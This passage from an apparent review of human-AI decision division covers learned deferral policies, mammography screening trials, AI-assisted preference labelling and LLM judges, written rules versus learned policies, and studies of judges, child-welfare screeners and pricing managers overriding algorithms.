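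On four streams of test data, this method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. It is for numerical predictions and requires the outcome of every case, no matter who was asked. It assumes that asking does not change the outcome. Weather and sales forecasts come close to meeting these conditions, but bail decisions do not because their labels are selective.

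When the system corrects people's answers, the human also only supplies information and the machine makes the final decision, even on cases it referred to a person. If the EU AI Act classes the system as high-risk, somebody would still need the power under Article 14 to reject the corrected answer, so the organisation would need a second human decision.

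## Tests of learned deferral in medicine and in AI training

Breast screening has produced some of the largest tests of how to divide cases between humans and machines. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) and consult colleagues about doubtful ones. Most mammograms show no sign of cancer and radiologists are scarce, so identifying which images a machine could safely handle would save a great deal of work.

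### Deferral on stored mammograms

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral policy for diagnostic programs that a hospital cannot retrain. CoDoC's only input is the program's score for each image. The researchers fitted it to past cases for which they had the score, the radiologists' decision and the eventual diagnosis.

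For each range of scores, CoDoC estimates how a handover would change sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared). Suppose 5% of women with cancer have scores near 0.3, where the program answers "no cancer", and radiologists find 60% of those cancers. Handing over these images raises sensitivity by 3 points. If 2% of women without cancer also score near 0.3 and radiologists wrongly recall 5% of them, specificity falls by 0.1 points. The hospital decides beforehand how much specificity it would give up for a point of sensitivity, and CoDoC hands over images in the score ranges where doing so is worthwhile at that rate. It smooths its estimates first, because a small dataset has few cancers at any given score.

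The main test of CoDoC used records of 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Ordinary double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC let the program decide some cases and passed the rest to double reading, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and the number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary gives a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the reduction calculated from these specificities is about 20%.

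A second test examined whether deferral could help, using chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. Five commercial programs had all done better than a group of radiologists at judging who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Adding CoDoC still raised the specificity of three programs by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but it did not improve the best two.

For those two, the researchers trained the policy on the test cases and allowed it up to ten score ranges for handovers. Even with that advantage, it hardly beat the program alone, so no policy that uses only the score could have helped much. An organisation can run this check on its own records before it builds a policy. A policy that also uses the image might still identify cases worth handing over.

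Later researchers have used the same approach to judge the stage of liver scarring. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a decision model that cut the number of radiologist assessments by 74% to 92%.

The radiologists in the CoDoC test had made their decisions years earlier, without knowing about the deferral policy. The test therefore shows that their past errors differed enough from the AI's for deferral to be useful, but it does not show how radiologists would perform if they received only the cases CoDoC defers to them.

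### Live screening in Germany and Sweden

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI program scored every examination and applied two thresholds that its developers had set on older data. It tagged examinations below the lower threshold, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. A safety net covered the most suspicious 1.5%, which scored above the upper threshold. If a radiologist found nothing in one of these, the program showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

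Radiologists chose whether to use the AI program for each examination, and at least one of the two radiologists used it for 260,739 women. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Adjusted recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

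The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The unadjusted detection rate was 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. The researchers changed their analysis plan when they discovered this, and their result held up under several checks, but it is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so some of the extra detection may lead to unnecessary treatment.

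PRAIM also recorded what happened when radiologists and the AI disagreed. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged "normal" and found only 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer.

Those 20 cancers came from 154,891 tagged examinations. If each of the two radiologists spent the measured average of 39 seconds per examination, they found one cancer per 170 hours of combined reading. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% less reading.

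However, the tag may have made radiologists less careful. Among examinations that the program classed as normal, they found one cancer per 4,300 in the control group and one per 7,700 in the AI group. These rates are based on only 25 and 20 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain part of the difference. Cancers that everyone missed will show up only in later follow-up.

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided self-selection by assigning women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results for 105,915 women. Half had standard double reading. For the others, an AI program scored the mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms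 scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 met the trial's requirement that AI be at most 20% worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

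The MASAI trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take about 590,000 women in each arm, eleven times as many as the trial had, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for two separate arms.

Of the three systems, only CoDoC used a learned policy to decide when to defer. The other two sorted cases by risk score and did not estimate how well radiologists would do on each kind of case.

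| Study | Design | How the system divided cases | Did the machine decide any case alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvijotham and colleagues (CoDoC) | Simulation on past records | Policy trained on scores, radiologists' decisions and diagnoses | Yes, but only in simulation |
| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | Live, not randomised | Two fixed thresholds on a risk score | No, two radiologists read every case |
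| Gommers and colleagues (MASAI) | Live, randomised | Risk score set the number of readers | No, at least one radiologist read every case |

The live studies therefore support using AI to direct radiologists' attention. They give only indirect evidence about leaving cases to the machine.

### Which preference labels need a person

Developers of language models face a similar choice between human and AI judgment when they collect preference labels. An annotator sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developers then train a reward model to score answers as the annotators would, and use it to improve the language model. Labels from another language model cost much less than human labels but are less reliable.

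Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use the reward model itself to decide which labels people should check:

1. A language model labels every pair of answers.
2. The developers train a reward model on those labels.
3. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it was given.
4. They keep the labels at the top of the ranking and reverse those at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly prefers the other answer.
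5. People label pairs from just above the very bottom, and the developers train a new reward model and repeat the process.

On two public datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries, this method was about as accurate as full human labelling and took 6% to 7% of the human work.

The method finds labels that conflict with the general pattern. If the language model makes a consistent mistake, such as always preferring the longer answer, the reward model will learn that mistake and rank the wrong labels among the safest. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data. That should expose a general misunderstanding, but with 100,000 pairs the sample would be at most 100, and a fault affecting 2% of them would appear about twice.

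Xu and colleagues also treat the human label as correct by definition, so a human override can never make a label worse. Real annotators are less dependable than this assumes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when people relabelled a human-verified dataset without AI tools, their labels matched the originals only 76% to 81% of the time. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a system for dividing annotation work at an online retailer, also treats human review as correct but acknowledges that reviewers can disagree. For such tasks, the basic test also needs an estimate of human error, perhaps from several people labelling the same sample independently.

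### Judges that pass on uncertain comparisons

Developers also use language models as judges to compare the answers of finished systems. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that uses several judges in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. If a judge's confidence is below a threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge is also unsure, the system gives no verdict and a person can decide.

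One way to estimate an AI judge's confidence is to give it a few examples of one annotator's preferences and ask for its verdict, then repeat this with examples from other annotators. Confidence is high when the verdicts agree. For GPT-4, this method more than halved the gap between the judge's confidence and how often it agreed with people.

The thresholds are set to guarantee a minimum rate of agreement with human majorities. Developers choose that rate, say 90%, and the risk they will accept that the calibration has misled them, say 10%. They then compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a calibration set of about 500 comparisons, starting with a very strict threshold and loosening it step by step. At each step they calculate a plausible upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, and they stop before it passes 10%, the most that a 90% agreement target allows.

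For example, a judge that accepts 200 of the comparisons and disagrees with people on 13 has an observed disagreement rate of 6.5% and an upper limit of about 9.4%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate would be 8%, but the upper limit would be about 11.1% and the threshold would fail. In 1,000 trial runs on summaries, GPT-4 with a threshold set from the observed rate alone reached 90% agreement less than half the time, while Jung and colleagues' method reached it in 91% of runs.

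To reach this reliability, their system gave no verdict on 44% of the summaries. On conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85% agreement with people, it gave a verdict on 63% of comparisons and used GPT-4 for fewer than a fifth of those. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so current models would probably leave fewer comparisons undecided, but the calibration works with any judge.

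People also found the undecided comparisons hard. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on these, compared with 90% on the comparisons that the system judged. Developers who send an uncertain comparison to one person may therefore learn less than they expect, and may need to ask several people.

The guarantee covers the average of all accepted verdicts, not each case type. The machine in the invented example is right on 92% of cases overall, so if it were equally confident about both types, it could meet a 90% guarantee while still deciding every type B case itself. The guarantee also depends on new comparisons resembling the calibration set. Jung and colleagues calibrated the method on answers from one set of chatbots and used it to judge answers from others. It still met its targets in over 90% of runs.

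Newer methods control different error rates, which a buyer could easily confuse. *SCOPE* (2026), like *Trust or Escalate*, limits errors among accepted verdicts. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) limits errors as a share of all comparisons, including those on which the judges abstain. If this system accepted verdicts on half the comparisons under a 10% limit, up to 20% of those verdicts could be wrong.

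Cheng and colleagues tested a panel of voting judges on 1,800 pairs of answers with human labels. They found that using one threshold for the whole panel can make a judge whose scores vary little abstain almost every time. For example, a judge that needs a threshold of 0.05 will rarely reach one of 0.20. They therefore gave each judge its own threshold, then tightened or loosened all the thresholds together until the panel's joint error was within the limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds the option of looking up evidence before deciding to abstain.

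### Combining human and AI raters

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler division of work between people and AI at Google DeepMind, using real people. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable judgments that agreed with the most common one. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of about five people.

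The AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower for 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using human votes for those sentences and AI ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, calls such combinations hybridisation.

The gain was about 30 sentences. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, people worked for about 61 hours, or two hours for each error removed. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave close to the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on a new set. The method is Chow's rule with a threshold tuned to the human raters' record.

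Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the human raters could see search results and quotations that the AI rater had collected, but not its verdict. In a later round, individual raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the collected evidence no longer made a significant difference.

### Simulated experts and the missing trial

Jain and colleagues point out that standard learning to defer treats people's ability as fixed. Many papers in the field use simulated experts instead of people. A policy can learn the strengths of experts like those of Verma and Nalisnick or Cao and colleagues by recognising the class of image. A real radiologist's errors also depend on experience, tiredness and facts missing from the image, and may follow no pattern that the policy can detect.

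The public image sets make the task easier in other ways. Every picture has a known label, and CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class. In the English screening records, only 1.6% of women had cancer, so even a large dataset contains few of the cases that matter most.

Studies with real experts usually take the experts' answers from records made without the machine present, as the CoDoC test did. Deferral would change the mix of cases the experts see, so their recorded error rates might no longer apply. If CoDoC passed a third of the mammograms to radiologists and these included two thirds of the cancers, the share with cancer among the mammograms they read would double from 1.6% to 3.2%. Radiologists who knew this might recall more women, and they would have fewer ordinary images for comparison.

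A prospective test would have to let the machine decide the cases the policy assigns to it, at least in a randomly chosen group, and compare the results with current practice and with the machine alone. In breast screening, researchers would need to follow women for two years or more to count missed cancers, and to count early cancers that might never have caused harm. If leaving cases to the machine is too risky at first, radiologists could read a random sample of them in parallel. This would show which cancers the radiologists catch and the machine misses, but not those that both miss.

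The test should also measure how accurately people judge the handed-over cases when they know why they are receiving them, how long each review takes, and how much delay it causes. These measurements would replace the basic test's assumptions about human accuracy and the burden of review. The researchers should repeat the measurements over several months, because Jain and colleagues' raters improved enough between rounds to change which kind of help was useful.

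The thresholds need testing under live conditions too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography program found more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the thresholds. A trial of deferral should therefore begin with a similar silent run, and the researchers should settle the thresholds before the machine decides any real cases.

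## Choosing between a written rule and a learned policy

When an organisation knows that people do better than its machine on some type of case, it can write a rule that sends every such case to a human, or train a policy that sends only some of them. In the invented example, the machine makes 35 errors on the 100 type B cases and the human makes 12, so a written rule that sends all 100 to the human leaves 12 errors.

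Suppose a learned policy can tell two groups of type B cases apart. In 60 cases, the machine is wrong 50% of the time and the human 10%. In the other 40, the machine is wrong 12.5% of the time and the human 15%. The policy overrides the machine only in the 60, which leaves 6 human errors and 5 machine errors, one fewer in total than under the rule, with 40 fewer reviews. But if the policy wrongly leaves 20 of the 60 to the machine, those 20 cases produce 10 errors instead of 2, and the total rises from 11 to 19.

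With errors at €200 each, the total expense for the 100 cases is:

| Arrangement | Reviews | Errors | Expense at €10 per review | Expense at €40 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 35 | €7,000 | €7,000 |
| Written rule | 100 | 12 | €3,400 | €6,400 |
| Learned policy | 60 | 11 | €2,800 | €4,600 |
| Learned policy that misses 20 cases | 40 | 19 | €4,200 | €5,400 |

The learned policy saves money mainly by reducing the number of reviews, so its benefit depends on what a review costs. At €40 per review, even the policy that misses 20 cases is cheaper than the written rule. At €10, that policy is more expensive than the rule, and missing nine of the 60 cases would be enough to cancel the savings. Where reviews are cheap compared with errors, small mistakes in a policy can easily cost more than the policy saves.

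A year's records may not show whether the split is real. On the 40 cases that the policy leaves to the machine, the human made 6 errors and the machine 5. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the human's value added runs from about −0.18 to 0.13 errors avoided per case, so a review might be worth as much as €25. This upper limit rules out reviews that cost €40 but not those that cost €10. The interval also assumes that engineers did not use these cases to find the split.

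Sometimes a simpler method makes the same split. If the 60 cases turn out to be scans with metal near the joint, staff can put that condition in the written rule. If the machine's confidence is calibrated, it will be about 50% on the 60 cases, 87.5% on the 40 and 95% on type A, so handing over every case below 80% would also work. A learned policy is worth the extra expense only if neither a short description nor the machine's confidence picks out the right cases.

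### Comparisons of learned and simple methods

Most direct comparisons are between learned policies and confidence thresholds, which are simpler but aren't the kind of written rules forecasting offices use. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies models that pass cases to other models, and shows that a threshold is enough when sorting cases by the first model's confidence gives the same order as sorting them by its advantage over the second. This condition fails if the second model is a specialist, or if some cases have unreliable labels, because the first model is unsure about those cases but the second may do no better.

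Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training had a large advantage when data were scarce. With 2,000 training cases and a simulated expert, their jointly trained system was right on 70.1% of cases. A method that trains one network for the task and another to predict the expert's errors, then compares their confidence, was right on 62.3%. Both methods are learned, so the comparison provides little evidence about written rules.

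Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, got the opposite result on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They compared two learned methods with five that apply a threshold to a measure of the program's uncertainty. If a method hands over the right images, the program's accuracy on the rest should rise. With the learned methods, accuracy rose at first but began to fall after about 15% of images had been handed over in one case and 40% in the other. Three of the uncertainty methods worked as intended, but another consistently lowered accuracy. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, one learned method mostly handed over images that the program would have classified correctly.

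However, neither learned method used any record of how doctors performed on these images, and both assigned a fixed penalty to each handover, so the study did not test the main advantage of learning to defer. It does show that a trained policy can be worse than a threshold at detecting the machine's mistakes.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, tested seven systems, including a plain confidence threshold and several of the learned methods described earlier. They looked only at the cases handed to people, because the change in overall accuracy understates the effect on those cases. In the invented example, the policy cuts the error rate by 40 percentage points on the 60 cases it hands over, but by only 2.4 points over all 1,000 cases. On pictures of galaxies, even the most accurate system was not significantly better than the machine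 alone. On chest X-rays, when the best system handed over 20% of the images, people's accuracy on those images was 21 percentage points higher than the machine's. The gain was 26 points for male patients, and smaller and not significant for female patients. A hospital would want to find out whether the gain really differs between the two groups before using the system, since these results do not prove that it does.

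### The case for a learned policy

The best argument for a learned policy is scale. At €40 per review, the policy in the example saves €1,800 per 1,000 cases. An office with 1,000 cases a year would not recover the cost of building and maintaining the policy, but an organisation with a million would save €1.8 million. A large organisation also has more scored cases to train on.

A learned policy can also respond to changes in a person's performance that a written rule would miss. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their own policy, which uses a person's recent results, was more accurate on three tasks than a policy without that information. The experts in those tasks were simulated, although on one task their accuracy followed the records of real annotators. A written rule could require a break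 every two hours, but it would not adjust for a radiologist who tires after one.

The main objection to a learned policy is that people's recorded accuracy may not hold for the cases the policy selects, a concern also raised about CoDoC. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found evidence for this objection. They ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with about 3% of the training images showing a collapsed lung. When the methods handed 10% of all images to people, those images included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. People who receive such cases see a very different mix from the one in the records.

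The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy pictures into smooth and non-smooth. People who saw equal numbers of each sorted 75% of the pictures correctly, while those who saw 90% of one kind sorted 65% or 66% correctly. The extra mistakes were on the common kind. Participants recognised 72% of smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but 62% when nearly all were. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. The participants were not experts, received no feedback and had no warning about the mix, so trained reviewers may do better.

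If the human's error rate on the 60 selected cases rose from 10% to 20%, the learned policy would leave 17 errors instead of 11. A written rule can cause the same problem if most of the cases it selects have the same right answer. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of right answers may be uneven, which takes almost no effort.

### The case for a written rule

A written rule is most useful for rare and severe events, because past records contain too few of them to train a policy. Even if a machine has made no mistakes on 300 cases of some kind, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which training tends to favour the party that is best on most cases everywhere, and the finished policy may hardly improve on always choosing that party. The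 paper's new loss function reduces this tendency in tests where all the "experts" were models. It cannot supply missing examples, but someone who understands why a machine might fail can write a rule before the first failure.

Whoever writes such a rule has no more data than the engineers, and may be sending people thousands of cases that the machine handles well. The rule is still reasonable if the possible harm is large enough. A €40 review that could prevent a loss of €1 million is worthwhile if it does so more than once in 25,000 cases. When the harm is ordinary, the rule should pass the same tests as a learned policy.

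Written rules can also use facts missing from the machine's inputs. The Australian matrix justified editing the forecast for thunderstorms over burning land, but not for the same storms elsewhere. Training a policy to reduce the average forecast error would not have led it to treat the two situations differently.

Engineers can reply that if staff can name a fact in a rule, they can usually record it in a database for a policy to use. This is true of fires, which agencies map, but much less true of what a doctor notices when a patient walks in. A policy can also serve users with different needs by weighting errors differently for each, as long as its estimates of human and machine accuracy are calibrated. The original softmax method does not ensure this calibration.

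Staff can read a written rule, object to it and point to cases it handles badly. They would have had trouble doing this with one of the policies Wundram and Baumgartner tested. It had learned to hand over mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the program would have classified them correctly. The researchers discovered this by plotting which images the policy handed over, but a doctor receiving them one at a time might never have noticed. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) notes that the law in some regulated fields requires models that people can interpret.

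A rule that everyone can read may still be unfair or wrong. If deferral helps men more than women, staff will not discover this by reading a rule that never mentions sex. They have to compare the results for the two groups, as they would with a learned policy.

Revising a written rule may take only a meeting and a memo, while revising a learned policy may take new human answers, training and tests. Wundram and Baumgartner had to train ten versions of each learned method to vary the share of images it handed over, and slight changes to the cost setting produced large jumps in that share. Policies that produce a separate score for each case are easier to adjust, because the organisation can move the threshold.

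Palomba and colleagues describe a way to check such a threshold even if nobody recorded the machine's answers on the handed-over cases. It compares the human's accuracy on cases just above the threshold with the machine's accuracy on cases just below it. If the human is better by more than the review cost, the policy should hand over more cases. The method assumes that cases on either side of the threshold are about equally hard, and its results apply only to cases near the threshold.

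### Combining the two

An organisation can put a learned score inside a written rule. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* does this for emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. An algorithm sorts the patients into seven groups by predicted risk. The hospital then chooses one action for each group: admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the doctor decide. This gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules, each short enough to print on a card.

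One of these rules leaves a single group to doctors and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of the patients who need a bed and 53.6% of those who do not, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for doctors alone. Among 1,000 patients of whom 420 need a bed, the rule would miss about 10 more patients who need one than doctors would, and avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions. Clinical guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients who need a bed, so a hospital should not use this rule. A more cautious rule automates only the 7.6% of decisions that involve the highest-risk group, where doctors had admitted everyone. The study evaluated all the rules on the same 724 patients, so the rule that performed best would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

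People can also write rules for when to trust a learned model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 online workers chose keywords for moderating comments. The system reported a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword and the model also classified it as toxic. One productive keyword was "you", which is useless alone, but the model was good at telling attacks from ordinary remarks in comments that contained it.

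When the model was combined with keyword rules, a larger share of the reported comments were toxic than when the model worked alone. The combination also beat keyword rules alone on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, but not on Reddit comments, where the model was much weaker. Toxic comments without a keyword went unreported in either case, so this design suits a task where missing some is acceptable.

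A program can also find the rules and teach them to people. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to spotting traffic lights in blurred road pictures. An algorithm looked for groups of similar pictures on which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group, for example as uncongested highways at night, and revised the description using pictures that the description had wrongly included or left out.

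People who used the AI without learning these rules were right on 77.2% of pictures, compared with 82.6% for people who had learned them. Accuracy was 81.4% when people saw the advice next to each picture instead, and 79.9% when they had both, but neither result differed significantly from 77.2%. On multiple-choice questions, where the AI was about 20 points better than people, learning the rules made no difference. The policy in *Policy Trees for Prediction* (2024) doesn't require this teaching. It is a decision tree trained to assign each case to one of several models or to none, and staff can read its branches as written conditions.

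A hospital might instead require a surgeon to review every recommendation to operate and use a learned policy for all other outputs. Suppose errors are ten times as harmful in 20 of the type B cases, 12 among the 60 and 8 among the 40. Mandatory review of all 20 adds eight reviews to the learned policy's 60. It also adds harm equal to about two ordinary errors, because the human is slightly worse than the machine on those eight. But if the policy is faulty and fails to send a third of the 60 for review, mandatory review prevents harm equal to 16 ordinary errors.

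Finally, staff can be allowed to take back a case that the policy left to the machine. Staff will need some such power anyway for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. This power is most useful when someone already knows a relevant fact, or when the person affected complains. If staff have to inspect every output to decide which cases to take back, they end up doing the reviews that the policy had saved them. They may also take back the wrong cases.

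### A decision procedure

1. Write the simplest rule that covers the machine's known weaknesses, and test it on new cases against the machine alone. Drop any case type where the value added does not exceed the review cost.
2. List the outputs and conditions where an error would be severe and past cases are too few to measure the risk. Require human review for these if the possible harm justifies it.
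3. For the remaining cases, estimate how much a perfect split would save in a year. If that is less than the expense of building and maintaining a policy, including the human answers needed to train it, keep the written rule.
4. Otherwise, try a confidence threshold first, then a small decision tree, then a full deferral policy. Move to a more complex method only if it lowers the combined expense of errors and reviews on new cases, and check the results separately for the groups of people affected.
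5. Run the chosen policy silently alongside the written rule. Have people answer a random sample of the cases it would leave to the machine, since its most expensive mistakes are likely to be there.
6. When the policy goes live, let staff reclaim cases and record why. If the same reason keeps recurring, add it to the written rule or to the policy's inputs.

With 1,000 cases a year, the organisation in the example would probably stop at step 3, because even a perfect split of type B would save it less than €2,000. With a million cases a year, it should go on to step 4, and might find that a threshold of 80% is all it needs.

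## How people use the power to override

Even a good intervention rule fails if staff approve everything the machine produces or override it in the wrong cases. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong, leads people to overlook problems the machine did not flag and to act on recommendations they should have rejected. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on both. Complex tasks and time pressure can make automation bias worse. Giving people some control over an algorithm can reduce their aversion to it.

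### Judges who overrule a risk score

Many American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial with the help of a program that estimates the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The program recommended detaining the 16% of defendants with the highest risk score for new crimes and releasing the rest. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

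Judges may override a program only because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To measure skill alone, the study compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the study compared the results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of those people, so their outcomes were missing, which is the selective-labels problem again. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could plot misconduct against release rates across judges and extend the line to a release rate of 100%, where no outcome would be missing. They repeated this for the defendants below each of a series of risk-score cutoffs.

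At the same release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the program. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the program, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, but it would have been an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Those figures imply that about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, though with a wide margin of error.

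The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the program. The standard error is 6.1 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. Differences between judges persisted, however, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's results in the first and second halves of their cases, after allowing for noise.

The researchers compared the judges who were very likely worse than the program with the rest. The two groups overrode the program at similar rates, and experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers, however, were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Both groups used the program's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors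 that did predict misconduct. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached far more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

*Man and machine* (2026) calls the evidence about the better judges suggestive because the sample is small. The evidence may also understate what judges can contribute elsewhere. These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that was not in the report.

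### Call screeners and faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that condensed hundreds of administrative data items into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without investigating. The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong.

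De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores to see what screeners had done when the program displayed a wrong one. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction. Screeners caught many of the underestimates. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of calls to investigation if the correct score was higher and around 30% otherwise. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% in the second. The screeners had not simply ignored the program, since the share of the highest-risk calls that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced.

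Screeners were worse at catching overestimates. Whether a score was too high made little difference to their decisions, except at the highest scores. They investigated 57% of the calls that the program had wrongly placed in the group needing a supervisor's approval, compared with 66% of all calls in that group. Some investigations of the wrongly placed calls may still have been justified, since the corrected score is also only an estimate.

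The screeners had advantages that the bail judges lacked. They had heard the call and could look up the original records, including those the program had misread, and many had done the job before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these mattered, and they wonder whether staff who have only worked with the score would do as well. The fault was also easier to notice than a slightly inaccurate risk estimate, because a screener who saw a long family history beside a low score had a reason to doubt the score.

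### Managers who change prices and stock

A company can test overrides more directly than a court can, by blocking some of them at random. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, did this at Zalando, a large European fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in one part of the range may know about a fashion trend that the algorithm has missed. They can override the algorithm, but only by lowering the price, and they must apply the same discount in every country.

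Before the first experiment, the researchers ranked the managers' proposed changes by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's. In the worse half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked the changes for randomly chosen groups of products for 15 days without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit without the blocking was small, and some of these products would have lost money.

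The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. It blocked every override in the treated groups, which had no significant effect on profit. But when the researchers split the overrides by the same ranking, blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though that increase was not statistically significant. A company that tested only a complete ban might have concluded that overrides made no difference. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show the full cost of leaving more stock unsold.

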